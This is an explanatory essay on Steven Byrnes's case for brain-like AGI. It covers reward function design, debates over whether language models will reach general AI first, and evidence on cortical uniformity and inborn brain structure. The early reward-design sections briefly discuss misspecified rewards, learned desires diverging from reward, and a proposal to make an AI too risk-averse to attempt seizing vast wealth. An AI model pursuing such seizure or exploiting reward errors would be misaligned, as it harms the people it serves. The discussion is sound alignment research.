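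One approach is to train networks to reproduce recordings from the brain's sensory areas, in the hope that the networks will be as hard to fool as human vision. This is one of the more practical approaches because recording methods are improving quickly. It could make LeCun's robot better at recognizing the child under the blanket, but it wouldn't give the robot a reason to care about her. Simulating an entire brain cell by cell would capture much more, but the work would have to begin with small animals, and simulating a human brain is a distant prospect. Training AI on recordings of people thinking is still at an early stage and needs far more data. Applying neuroscientists' methods for analyzing brain activity to artificial networks is easier to try now, since researchers can record every unit and rerun an experiment as often as they like.

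The roadmap also covers working out the brain's own loss functions, which Marblestone and colleagues called cost functions in 2016. This route is the closest to Byrnes's work. Its basic difficulty is that many different drives can produce the same behavior. A child who shares a toy might enjoy the other child's pleasure, want praise or fear a scolding. Measuring the brain circuits themselves could help narrow the possibilities.

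### A field of reward function design

Byrnes thinks almost everyone has neglected the question of what the reward should be, though all these proposals depend on it. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, written in December 2025, he says that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on that question and the rest on how to maximize the reward. The reward can matter more than anything else in the code. If programmers reverse its sign in a program that learns to win at Othello, the program becomes very good at losing instead. He sees the same imbalance in AI-related neuroscience, where researchers study how the brain learns from reward much more than what it finds rewarding. He calls the proposals by Hawkins, LeCun, and Silver and Sutton "cursory and flawed", but gives them credit for having proposals at all.

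He wants the new field to combine two kinds of research. Neuroscientists would find out how the brain's reward function produces compassion and respect for norms, and AI researchers would look for reward functions that make an agent care about people for their own sake. He would also like to know if no such function exists.

The field wouldn't start from nothing. Curiosity rewards pay an agent for reaching situations it can't yet predict, which helps it explore, though an agent of this kind can get stuck watching a screen of random static. Reward shaping adds hints along the way to a distant goal. The computer scientists Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to do this without changing which behavior is best. Leaving aside any discount for delay, the hint is:

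bonus = progress score of the new position − progress score of the old position

A racing boat that earns a reward of 2 for moving from point 3 to point 5 on a course loses that reward if it circles back to point 3, so it gains nothing by going in circles. Adding rewards this way, called shaping, speeds up learning but preserves any mistake in the original reward, so it doesn't make the goal safer.

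Other methods infer what people want. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from someone's behavior to the reward that would explain it. Inverse reward design treats the reward function itself as evidence of what the designer meant. For example, if a designer tested a robot only on grass and dirt, a reward function that ignores lava isn't evidence that lava is fine, so the robot should remain uncertain about lava and avoid it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) extends this method by having the designer choose between possible rewards that the system presents. This addresses badly written rewards more directly than anything in LeCun's paper or Silver and Sutton's, although the system still needs sensible starting assumptions about how designers make mistakes.

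Evidence from self-driving cars, a much narrower problem, suggests that Byrnes is right to worry. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* applied eight simple checks to published reward functions and found flaws in nearly all of them. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* describes how experts usually write reward functions. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure is accurate but hard to learn from, so they adjust a more detailed substitute by hand until the agent does better. Reward functions are hard to get right even for driving, where people largely agree on what good performance means.

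One of Byrnes's ideas in *Reward Function Design* draws on how people fear spiders. An inborn circuit can detect a large spider in view, but not one behind the sofa. If only the sight of it were unpleasant, people would learn to feel better by closing their eyes. He thinks the brain avoids this by letting the reward system itself generalize, so that merely believing a spider is near triggers real displeasure. An AI with a similar system could find a harmful plan unpleasant while still thinking about it. Another idea is to stop adjusting an AI's desires before it learns to exploit every error in the reward, but he thinks stopping all such learning on a set date is too crude and stopping it selectively brings new problems.

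One reader of that post claimed to have a satisfactory answer already, drawing on work by the philosopher William MacAskill. Engineers would make the AI strongly averse to risk and pay it for its work. Its satisfaction with wealth *w* would be:

satisfaction = 1 − e^(−*αw*)

If *α* is 0.01 per dollar, a guaranteed payment of $500 gives a satisfaction of about 0.993. Even the wealth of the whole universe can't give more than 1, so an attempt to seize that wealth with a 99% chance of success is worth at most 0.99. The AI would therefore prefer the $500. This holds for an AI that already values wealth this way. The reader argued that training could reliably produce such an AI, which is a strong claim because an agent's learned desires can differ from its reward.

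Byrnes raised this difficulty when another reader recommended mathematical descriptions of safe goals. He replied that a description of what an AI should want is different from a reward function, which has to be code that runs, and that training might still produce other desires. He added that if someone could write the right motives perfectly in code, they could put them straight into the planner and skip reward learning.

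A third reader suggested having a computer search for good reward functions by testing many in simulated societies. Byrnes agrees that some settings, such as the strength of each drive, will need trial and error. But researchers would first need a family of reward functions that includes some good ones, and a test whose results carry over to the real world. An AI that passed every test in a society of simulated agents might feel compassion for other AIs but not for humans.

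## The view that language models will reach general AI first

The search for a safe reward function would matter less if language models reached general AI before anyone worked out how the brain does it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see language models as on a continuous path to superintelligence. If they are right, brain-like AGI will come too late to matter much, or nobody will need it.

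### The case for language models

Part of the case is simply that the models keep getting better. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long skilled people take over a set of tasks, and then works out the length of task that a model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026 it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the figure doubles roughly every four months. To get from 16 hours to 2,000, about one person's working year, would take:

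number of doublings = log₂(2,000 ÷ 16) ≈ 7

Seven doublings at four months each would take 28 months, from spring 2026 to the middle of 2028. The trend may not last that long, but progress has been faster since 2024 than before.

Language models no longer learn by imitation alone. They also go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so a model could in principle find methods that no person has written down. Information theory suggests that this should work badly, because a model may write a million word fragments and learn only whether it passed or failed, which is at most one bit of information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that reinforcement learning provides about a millionth as much information per unit of computing as pretraining, though it cautions that these figures are upper limits.

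Yet reinforcement learning works well on language models. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), Beren Millidge, a neuroscientist who also works on AI, calls this "profoundly mystifying" and tries to explain it. If the usual theory underestimated how much reinforcement learning could add, it is a poor guide to when the gains will stop.

Language models might also invent whatever they lack. They are especially good at programming, which makes up much of AI research, and companies train them hard for it. Language models could then discover brain-like AGI on the way to superintelligence, years after they have transformed the economy.

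### Has machine learning already found what the cortex does?

Millidge has written that machine learning research has already discovered much of how the cortex works. If so, the discovery Byrnes is waiting for has largely been made. In *GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023), Millidge argues that the brain's sensory areas learn much as the best AI systems do, by predicting their input, and that brains and artificial networks come to represent the world in similar ways. He adds that the two share weaknesses, such as trouble with mental arithmetic.

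*The brain-AI convergence* (Ohmae and Ohmae, 2025) also compares transformers with the cortex and the cerebellum, and identifies shared computations based on world models that can both predict and generate. The University of Oxford describes a model by Kevin Nejad and colleagues in which the layers of the cortex carry out self-supervised learning, where a system trains itself by predicting its own data. Experimenters can test the model's predictions, but the model alone doesn't show that real cortex works this way.

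Byrnes also thinks the cortex learns by prediction, so these parallels don't show whether he or Millidge is right. Two systems that learn about the same world may represent it alike even if they learn by different rules. Artificial networks also resemble real neurons only loosely. Quanta Magazine (2025) quotes the historian Matthew Cobb calling the 1940s theory of neurons behind these networks "complete rubbish". That doesn't refute Millidge either, since a network could do the same job as the cortex without being wired like it.

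It matters more whether the networks can do what brains do. Children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, and Byrnes argues that a language model trained without any grammatical text would never do the same. Millidge himself points out in *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022) that even animals with tiny brains act flexibly in a complex, uncertain world, and these animals do so without learning from human writing.

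Supporters of Millidge's view also note that several newer network designs match the transformer without clearly beating it. They conclude that scale matters more than any undiscovered method. But all these designs could share a limit that comes from how developers train them. Millidge has good evidence that brains and artificial networks share one important principle, but not that it is the only one that matters.

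### Millions of models in a sealed box

Byrnes thinks language models lack the ability to manage their own projects as humans always have. People found companies without nonhuman help in choosing the next task or getting back on course, but today's models still need humans for this. In *Foom & Doom 1* he predicts that language models will never pass his billion-dollar company test unaided, however much training and supporting software developers add.

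Byrnes gave his main thought experiment in an early 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. Over thousands of years, millions of people on a planet invented language, science and a hundred-trillion-dollar economy without any information from outside. Byrnes imagined sealing millions of language models in a box for the same length of time, with a virtual world to explore but no new training data. He doesn't think they would keep inventing ideas and building on them.

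Byrnes's reason is that a model's parameters stay fixed while people use it. Anything new has to fit in the context window, the text the model can take into account at once. Byrnes accepts that a model might come up with a new mathematical concept, but he doubts that it could then spend months exploring the concept and building a field on it, because the growing body of knowledge would never enter its parameters. People learn this way all the time, even when they pack groceries and gradually get a feel for what goes where. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* similarly points out that a language model normally starts each conversation with no memory of the last one.

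In the comments on *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (March 2026), Byrnes argues that a language model can't learn a new subject by taking notes. His example is linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, in which a student has to understand how to multiply matrices before she can understand eigenvectors. Her brain changes as she reads, so the same page is easier a week later. In Byrnes's view, a language model has to make sense of its notes from scratch each time, just as it would a textbook. It produces each word fragment by passing its whole context window through a fixed number of layers, and he argues that these are too few to work through a new subject from the beginning.

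One reader replied that notes do get around the limit on layers. A model could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation suited to itself, and build on it to reach the next idea. Reinforcement learning could train it to write better explanations. Byrnes doubted that any explanation could be good enough. Neither had experimental evidence, and another reader who found Byrnes persuasive still wondered why such notes couldn't work.

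Shapira made the more practical suggestion that developers could have another program watch the model at work, write down what it learned, and retrain it every few days. Byrnes said later in the interview that the retraining would have to keep adding good knowledge without limit, and that language models can't do this. This is the weakest part of his case. His argument is strong against a model whose parameters never change, but companies can change them. He needs to show that a model retrained on its own work would accumulate mistakes faster than knowledge, and he has given little reason to expect this in subjects where a computer can check the answers.

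### Where the models' abilities come from

Byrnes is on firmer ground when he describes how language models became capable. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (July 2026), he compares the contribution of reinforcement learning to an elephant and that of imitation to Mount Everest. He illustrates this by counting how many times each kind of training would have to double a model's chance of success:

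doublings = log₂(chance after training ÷ chance before)

Suppose that a network with random parameters has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of completing a task. If imitation raises this to 0.1%, it has doubled the chance about 322 times. If reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%, it has doubled the chance about 10 more times. These numbers are invented, but several early papers on reinforcement learning for language models found that models without it could often solve the same problems given enough attempts.

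*ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025) claims to have found problems that a model could solve only after reinforcement learning, however many attempts it had before. Byrnes suspects that the earlier model could already do each step some of the time, and that the ability only looks new because training made the steps more reliable. If a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row and a model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. If its accuracy rises to 95% per step, it will succeed about 36% of the time.

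A reader objected that a small amount of training could still change the things that matter most, such as a model's goals and general reasoning skill, and Byrnes broadly agreed. His count explains well where today's abilities came from, but it doesn't show how much further reinforcement learning can take them. He says nobody yet knows whether checkable rewards are enough to master a subject far from anything humans have thought about. He doesn't consider the idea absurd in principle, because AlphaZero surpassed centuries of human knowledge of Go within three days.

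### Why 5 to 25 years

Byrnes's June 2025 estimate puts the arrival of brain-like AGI between about 2030 and 2050. He doesn't rule out the early end because AI can change quickly. Large language models went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and that included time to build enormous data centers and train a workforce, which he thinks brain-like AGI would hardly need. In 2012, few AI researchers worked on deep learning. He doubts that brain-like AGI will take less than five years because of where he thinks researchers are now.

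For the far end, Byrnes argues that important ideas can be simple and still take a long time to find. People took decades to put wheels on suitcases after it became possible. Statisticians were confused about cause and effect until Judea Pearl and others gave them a clear framework, and nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize. These examples counter the claim that a better method would already have been found if it existed. They don't show when it will be found, and Byrnes doesn't claim they do.

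The estimate could still be right even if language models reached general AI in 2028, since it is about a different invention. But it would then matter much less, because AI with many of the same abilities would already exist.

### The results of 2026

Language models have improved the most at mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems from the research group Epoch AI. When its top tier appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems. The model then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. These results count against the expectation that language models would stall at difficult reasoning.

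Byrnes had made a narrower claim in *Foom & Doom 1*, that imitation has a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge and it is unclear how to get much beyond it. FrontierMath doesn't test this claim, because its problems have known answers, but new theorems would. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026), OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors. If even a modest share of the results are correct and new, the ceiling is higher than Byrnes suggested.

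Seven hundred separate results would not by themselves answer the sealed-box argument, because they could all be small steps from existing mathematics. In July, commenting on earlier results, Byrnes said that mathematicians who know the background can understand a language model's proof quickly, using ideas they already have. He contrasted this with the two centuries in which mathematicians built up number theory, with each generation relying on concepts the last had invented. The seven hundred results would be a stronger answer if the later ones depended on concepts that the model had introduced in the earlier ones.

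The evidence on AI research fits his view less well. In 2025 he predicted that language models would remain research tools in the same category as Google or a code editor. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervise the work and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact figure should be treated with caution. But even if the ratings are generous, they describe a larger role in research than a code editor has.

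Kirgis and colleagues ran a more independent check in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. This fits Byrnes's view that the models do worst when they have to find their own direction, though it is only two cases, and stronger models have come out since.

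METR warned in May that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so its measurements don't help with the longer projects in dispute. A skilled person can finish a 16-hour task without inventing a field of knowledge, and a model can probably fit most of what it needs into its context window. Byrnes predicts that models will have trouble with projects lasting months or years, in which each discovery depends on earlier ones. The extrapolation to 2,000 hours assumes that such projects differ from shorter tasks only in length.

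None of these results comes close to passing the company test. An AI that leads research inside Anthropic still relies on people to run the business and choose its aims. The results also have no bearing on Byrnes's claim that a different and more powerful method exists.

Byrnes has changed his view somewhat. In the interview with Shapira, he withdrew his old prediction that language models would "plateau", since chess programs keep improving at chess without becoming general, and admitted that the models can now do more than he would have guessed. In July he still held that they will never manage a certain kind of figuring things out, but said he found it hard to turn this into concrete predictions. This makes his view harder to test, because if each new achievement is judged afterwards to have been close enough to the training data, almost nothing can count against the sealed-box argument.

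### If the two routes meet

Even if Byrnes is right about the sealed box, he could be wrong about what comes first. A reader who discussed linear algebra with him argued that automating AI research may not require years of building concept upon concept. Researchers already have well-developed ideas about statistics, learning and efficient computing, and many improvements need only small additions to them. Language models that never invent a new science could still run enough experiments to find the method that Byrnes expects humans to find.

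In 2025, Byrnes gave two answers to the suggestion that language models might discover the new method. He didn't expect them to, and he wasn't sure it would change what he should work on, because the method would bring the same dangers whoever discovered it. The second answer is reasonable for someone studying those dangers, but it doesn't support his timeline. A million AI assistants working around the clock could shorten a 25-year search even if none of them had the decisive idea. Anthropic's figures make a shorter search more plausible than it was when he wrote.

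Language models could also become part of the new system. A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* argued that the first version of any brain-like method would be weak and inefficient, so developers would combine it with language models to get useful results sooner. Developers could also train it to imitate far more human text than any person reads. The reader wrote that human brains don't learn this way but might do better if they could. Companies already have the language models and would have strong commercial reasons to try this.

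Some developers are trying to add continual learning to language models. In February 2026 the company Sakana presented a network that turns a document into a small change to a model's parameters, without the usual slow retraining. Byrnes didn't think this amounted to real continual learning. He says that if a language model ever did learn continually, its learning would come from the code that kept retraining it, and no longer from imitation. He also expects it would be less friendly than today's models. It would then be hard to say which side of the debate was right, since the system would have started as a language model but come to learn more as a brain does.

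### What would settle it

Byrnes has proposed an experiment in which researchers would remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a language model's training data and train the model from scratch. They would then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window and ask it hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail. Nobody had tried the experiment when he described it in March 2026.

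A success would badly weaken his case, because it would show that a model with fixed parameters can learn a deep subject and extend it. A failure would be weaker evidence, because the reader who disagreed with him also expects current models to fail. That reader thinks larger models might succeed, so researchers would have to repeat the test as models improved. The experiment would also be expensive, since so much of modern science and computing depends on linear algebra.

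Mathematicians may get an answer sooner by watching what the models publish. Byrnes would be wrong about the sealed box if a language model spent months developing mathematics, without people supplying the ideas, and the result was so new that experts needed months of study to follow it. The company test would settle more, because a language model that passed it without help would show that Byrnes was wrong about what language models can do. If models keep excelling at mathematics and programming for another decade but people still have to run every long project, it will be much harder to argue that the models only need more training.

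## Whether the cortex runs one learning algorithm or relies on inborn structure

Byrnes thinks the human cortex uses the method that language models lack. His case depends on two claims. The first, which neuroscientists call cortical uniformity, is that every part of the cortex runs more or less the same algorithm. The second is that the cortex learns from scratch, starting without useful content.

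In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes argues that anyone who accepts that the cortex runs a single algorithm should also accept that it learns from scratch, although the two claims are separate. The adult cortex handles sight, hearing, movement, language and planning. Byrnes can't see how one algorithm could end up doing such different jobs except by learning them, much as transformers can learn to produce text, images, music or commands for a robot.

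Byrnes accepts that the cortex varies from place to place. Most of it has six layers, but some older parts have only three, and the visual cortex of primates has more than six. The thickness of the layers, the shapes of the neurons and the long-range connections also vary. He counts all these differences as inborn wiring and settings for one algorithm. In his view, a researcher who really understood how one area worked would be well on the way to understanding every other. He takes the gradual transition from three-layered to six-layered cortex as a sign that both run the same algorithm. Engineers can gradually shrink part of a neural network and keep it working at each step, but nobody could turn a sorting program into a puzzle solver through such gradual, working steps.

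### Why it matters whether the algorithm is simple

If Byrnes is right that the cortex runs one learning algorithm, a few people could find that algorithm suddenly. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he describes the cortex as about 100 million repeating units and calls it the "secret sauce" of human intelligence. He points out that little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, yet humans with the same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. He can imagine a learner with general principles, such as "things are often composed of other things", eventually inventing quantum mechanics, but not a collection of intricate special-purpose tricks doing so.

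If the cortex were a collection of tricks, engineers would have to discover them one by one, and no single paper could suddenly make AGI possible. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts the same two pictures of the brain and points out that they lead to different predictions about the route to AGI, the value of neuroscience and how much AGI would differ from people.

A simple algorithm could still be hard to get working. One reader who shares much of Byrnes's picture of the brain expected that reproducing cortical learning would take much experimentation and that the answer would come gradually.

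### Columns and rerouted eyes

The idea that the cortex is uniform goes back to Vernon Mountcastle, whose work inspired the Thousand Brains Project. In the 1950s he lowered electrodes into the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. Neurons above and below one another responded to the same kind of touch, while an electrode inserted at a slant passed through neurons that responded to different kinds. In 1978 he proposed that these columns of neurons differ mainly in what they connect to.

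Columns are less regular than this suggests. Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams pointed out in 2005 that one well-known type is present in some squirrel monkeys and missing in others, with no obvious effect on their sight. In 2025, a large American collaboration called MICrONS published a map of about a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex, with over 500 million connections. Neurons that responded to similar things were more likely to connect, both across layers and between neighboring visual areas. This fits the idea that the cortex is uniform, but the map covers only visual areas, and the mouse had been using its eyes for weeks, so experience may have shaped the wiring.

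Changing the input to a piece of cortex is a more direct test. Mriganka Sur's group at MIT operated on day-old ferrets so that nerve fibers from the eye grew into the auditory thalamus, which normally passes sound signals to the auditory cortex. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) showed that neurons in these animals' auditory cortex came to prefer lines at particular angles, and that neurons with the same preference clustered together, as they do in the visual cortex. *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections* (Pallas, Littman and Moore, 1999) found that the surgery changed the connections between the two hemispheres but not those from the thalamus to the cortex, so the new pattern of activity had apparently reshaped the cortex's own wiring.

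Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur then tested whether the ferrets saw or heard with this cortex. They rewired only one hemisphere. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes the test clearly. The researchers trained the ferrets to go left for a light shown to the normal hemisphere and right for a sound. Then they showed a light to the rewired hemisphere. A ferret that experienced it as a sound should have gone right, but the ferrets went left. They largely lost this ability when the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex. Before that, they could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though less sharply than with normal sight.

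In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) accept these results but doubt the usual interpretation. They argue that a ferret can notice a light without using the map of line angles in its auditory cortex, so nobody has shown that the animal uses the map. They think the auditory cortex applied an operation it already had to an unusual input. In their view, the cortex can't take on truly new functions at any age, because inborn structure limits what each area can do.

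The stripe test shows that the ferrets could do more than notice a light, though it didn't involve angles either. Makin and Krakauer's preferred explanation, that different sensory areas process their inputs in similar ways, is close to cortical uniformity. Their criticism is stronger against the idea that any part of the cortex could do any job. Sight and hearing both involve finding patterns in a stream of sensation, but nobody has rewired a ferret's auditory cortex for a different kind of job, such as planning.

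### The visual cortex of people born blind

In blind people, the visual cortex can be used for tasks quite unlike seeing. Reading Braille activates it in people blind from an early age. Leonardo Cohen and colleagues showed in 1997 that this activity contributes to reading, because magnetic pulses over the visual cortex made such people misread Braille. Another team described a woman, blind from birth, who lost the ability to read Braille after strokes damaged her visual cortex on both sides, though her sense of touch was otherwise normal.

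The neuroscientist Marina Bedny concludes from research of this kind that human cortical areas are "cognitively pluripotent" at birth, meaning they can take on a wide range of unrelated functions. Makin and Krakauer reply that much of the cortex receives input from several senses in everyone, so blindness may strengthen connections that already existed. Both views could be partly right. A weak connection from the language areas can let the visual cortex help with reading, but it doesn't explain how the visual cortex learned to do so.

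Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. *Retinotopic-like maps of spatial sound in primary ‘visual’ cortex* found that their primary visual cortex contained a map of where sounds came from, laid out like the map of visual space in a sighted person. Blind people who didn't use echoes had no such map. The paper suggests that the layout forms without sight and that echolocators use it. If so, a child is born with the layout but has to learn what to put on it, and Byrnes allows this sort of inborn structure.

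### Monkeys that never saw a face

Adults have patches of cortex that respond much more to faces than to other things, in roughly the same places in everyone. People who lose the best known of these patches have lasting trouble with faces. The patches look like an inborn module, so Michael Arcaro and colleagues (2017) tested whether they develop without experience of faces. As *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* recounts, they raised macaques for a year without letting them see a face. The human carers wore masks, and dividers hid the other monkeys. Brain scans showed no face patches, but patches for hands, bodies and scenes, all of which the monkeys had seen, were in their usual places. When the monkeys later saw faces, their face patches never became as strong as those of other monkeys.

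Normally raised monkeys don't start with these patches either. In *Development of the macaque face-patch system*, researchers scanned four infants repeatedly and saw the patches emerge over the first year. Arcaro's team thinks the patches form in consistent locations because monkeys are born with a map of the visual field and look straight at faces, so faces keep falling on the same part of the map. This can't be the whole explanation in humans, because a 2020 study found that the usual face area responded when people born blind touched models of faces. Inborn connections to other regions probably help determine where the face area forms.

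Some interest in faces does seem to be inborn. *Face processing in animal models*, a 2024 review, describes Japanese macaques that went several months without seeing faces and still preferred them to other things. Byrnes expects this, citing evidence in *Two subsystems* that the human brainstem directs a newborn's attention to faces, which would give the cortex plenty of them to learn from. But the monkeys that Arcaro's team raised without seeing faces showed no such preference, perhaps because an early preference fades if it goes unused for a year.

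Heather Kosakowski and colleagues reported in 2022 that human babies between about two and nine months old also already had areas that responded selectively to faces, bodies and scenes. Byrnes points out, however, that a three-month-old has had about 4 million waking seconds to learn. Specialized regions can also form in a system that starts with random connections. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained an image-recognition network on pictures without faces. It still developed units selective for faces, though they were less specialized than usual. A face area in adults is therefore weak evidence that the area is inborn.

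### The case for inborn knowledge

Pinker, Tooby and Cosmides argue from the problems our ancestors had to solve. A general learner, they say, would have to consider far too many possibilities, whereas a mechanism built for choosing a mate or spotting a cheat could work quickly. Cosmides's best-known evidence comes from a logic puzzle in which people decide which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. Usually fewer than a quarter get it right when the rule concerns letters and numbers. Most get it right when the rule concerns someone taking a benefit without having earned it, even if the rule comes from an invented tribe. But her subjects were adults who had spent years noticing and caring about who cheats, so the result can't show that their skill was inborn, let alone inborn in the cortex.

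Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, believes that babies begin with a rough understanding of objects and people, something like the software that simulates physics in a video game. Babies a few months old look longer when one solid object seems to pass through another, apparently in surprise. Byrnes asks of any such finding whether it is reliable, whether the baby could have learned it, perhaps even in the womb, and which part of the brain is responsible. He is wary because two respected books state as fact that newborns imitate an adult sticking out their tongue, although other researchers think babies put out their tongues at anything interesting, including flashing lights and bursts of music.

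These are fair questions, but they make his hypothesis hard to refute. If a baby can do something at birth, Byrnes can attribute it to the brainstem, and if the ability takes a few months to appear, he can say that the cortex learned it. Only evidence about where in the brain an ability comes from can decide the matter, and there is some. Rats whose cortex is surgically removed soon after birth still groom, play and mate. Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex doesn't control a baby's movements at birth and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond.

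Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, concludes from evidence in other animals that most animal behavior comes from the genome rather than from a clever learning algorithm. A colt walks within hours of birth and a spider hunts as soon as it hatches, so neither has had time to learn much. Some species of deer mice dig long, complex burrows and others dig short, simple ones, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind typical of their own. Natural selection favors inborn behavior because an animal that performs at 98% of its adult ability from birth is more likely to survive than one that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up.

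Byrnes objects that Zador treats the brain as a single unit. Both cite the mouse's escape reflex, which Byrnes places in the brainstem. The colt and the deer mice could likewise depend mainly on parts of the brain that Byrnes already considers inborn. Zador also calls humans an outlier because we spend so long learning, so his animal examples are weakest as evidence about the human cortex, which is Byrnes's main concern.

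Zador's example of the hippocampus is harder for Byrnes to explain, because Byrnes counts the hippocampus as cortex. The hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular spot. They appear when a rat pup first explores open space outside the nest. The pup still has to learn each new place, so Byrnes could call the place cells part of the learning machinery. But then he has to accept that this machinery is already suited to space, which makes it less clear what it means to say that the hippocampus starts out useless.

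Zador notes that the visual and auditory cortex have similar wiring, despite some differences, and thinks one basic circuit may underlie many of the things mammals do. He and Byrnes disagree mainly about how much is built into that circuit before the animal has any experience.

### What fits into 750 megabytes

The size of the genome seems to settle this question in Byrnes's favor. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs, and each can be one of four types, which takes 2 bits to record:

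capacity = 3 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes

Zador estimates that the brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. Naming the neuron at the far end of a connection takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits:

full wiring list = 10¹⁴ × 37 bits ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is about 600,000 times the capacity of the whole genome, which also has to specify the rest of the body. Even at one bit per connection, the conservative estimate in *Lost in translation*, the list would be nearly 17,000 times too long. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, so its genome has ample room for a complete list of their connections.

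The calculation rules out a human genome that lists the brain's connections one by one, but not inborn knowledge, because a short rule can produce a very large network. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbors" specifies a grid of any size. But a grid can't do much, and it wasn't obvious that short rules could produce a network with a specific skill.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, showed that they can. They gave every neuron in an artificial network a label, a bit like the molecules on the surface of a real neuron. A much smaller network, which they called the genome, calculated from two neurons' labels how strongly to connect them. The researchers trained the large network briefly, adjusted the small one to reproduce its connections, rebuilt the large network from the small one, and repeated the cycle.

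One network for recognizing handwritten digits had 636,010 adjustable numbers. A version built from a genome of 1,973 numbers got 94% of digits right before any training of its own, compared with 10% for guessing and 98% for a fully trained network. A version built from only 613 numbers still got 79% right. Accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, so the skill depended on the arrangement of those strengths. A network for the video game *BeamRider* played almost as well as a trained one from the start, even when its genome was about 3,500 times smaller than the network.

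The experiments have limits. Relative to the wiring, the genome would have to be over a hundred times smaller in the brain than in the experiments. Shuvaev and colleagues also let each generation pass on what it had learned, which they acknowledge is biologically unrealistic. Their networks started out better than random ones, but on an image-recognition task they learned no faster. Still, the results show that a small genome doesn't imply a cortex without inborn structure.

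They also bear on the idea of "evolutionary pretraining", which compares evolution to the first stage of training a language model and childhood to a little extra training at the end. Byrnes rejects the comparison because he thinks the cortex starts with random connections. Zador objects that parents can pass on only what fits in the genome, whereas a developer who adapts a trained network usually copies most or all of its connections. Even so, Shuvaev and colleagues found that a compressed network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles was as good a starting point for reading house numbers as an uncompressed one, so some form of evolutionary pretraining is possible. People have been reading for only about 5,000 years, too short a time for evolution to have built a reading module, yet most readers develop a brain area for it in nearly the same place. This suggests that evolutionary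 pretraining isn't always necessary.

Byrnes has a better argument for an empty start than the size of the genome. In parts of the brain such as the cerebellum and the hippocampus, huge numbers of tiny neurons mix incoming signals in many combinations. He thinks the fine details of this mixing are random, and even genetically identical fruit flies have different connections at the equivalent stage. If a neuron's inputs are random, no gene can specify in advance what to do with its output, so the next stage has to learn this, however large the genome is. But the mixing is random only at a small scale, so genes could still determine which kinds of signal reach which region. Also, not every part of the cortex has these neurons.

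### Which version of the claim survives

Hardly anyone, including Hawkins, believes that the cortex is identical everywhere. A 2016 map by Matthew Glasser and colleagues divides it into 180 distinct areas. The weaker claim, that these areas share a basic way of learning but differ in their wiring and settings, has good support in the sensory areas. Evidence from blind people suggests that the claim also holds somewhat beyond those areas. The evidence is weaker for the areas that handle planning and reasoning, the abilities that matter most for AGI, because no experiment comparable to the ferret experiments has tested them.

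The claim that the cortex starts without any useful content is less secure. It fits the evidence on faces, where researchers looked for inborn content and didn't find it, but it fits the evidence on the layout of space poorly. There is also no clear point at which the cortex "starts" learning, because, as one reader of Byrnes's post pointed out, neurons are already active and adjusting their connections while the brain is still forming. Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from years of finding that the hypothesis explains things well. That is a good reason for him to keep working on it, but other people should give his experience less weight, because he also chose what to explain and how.

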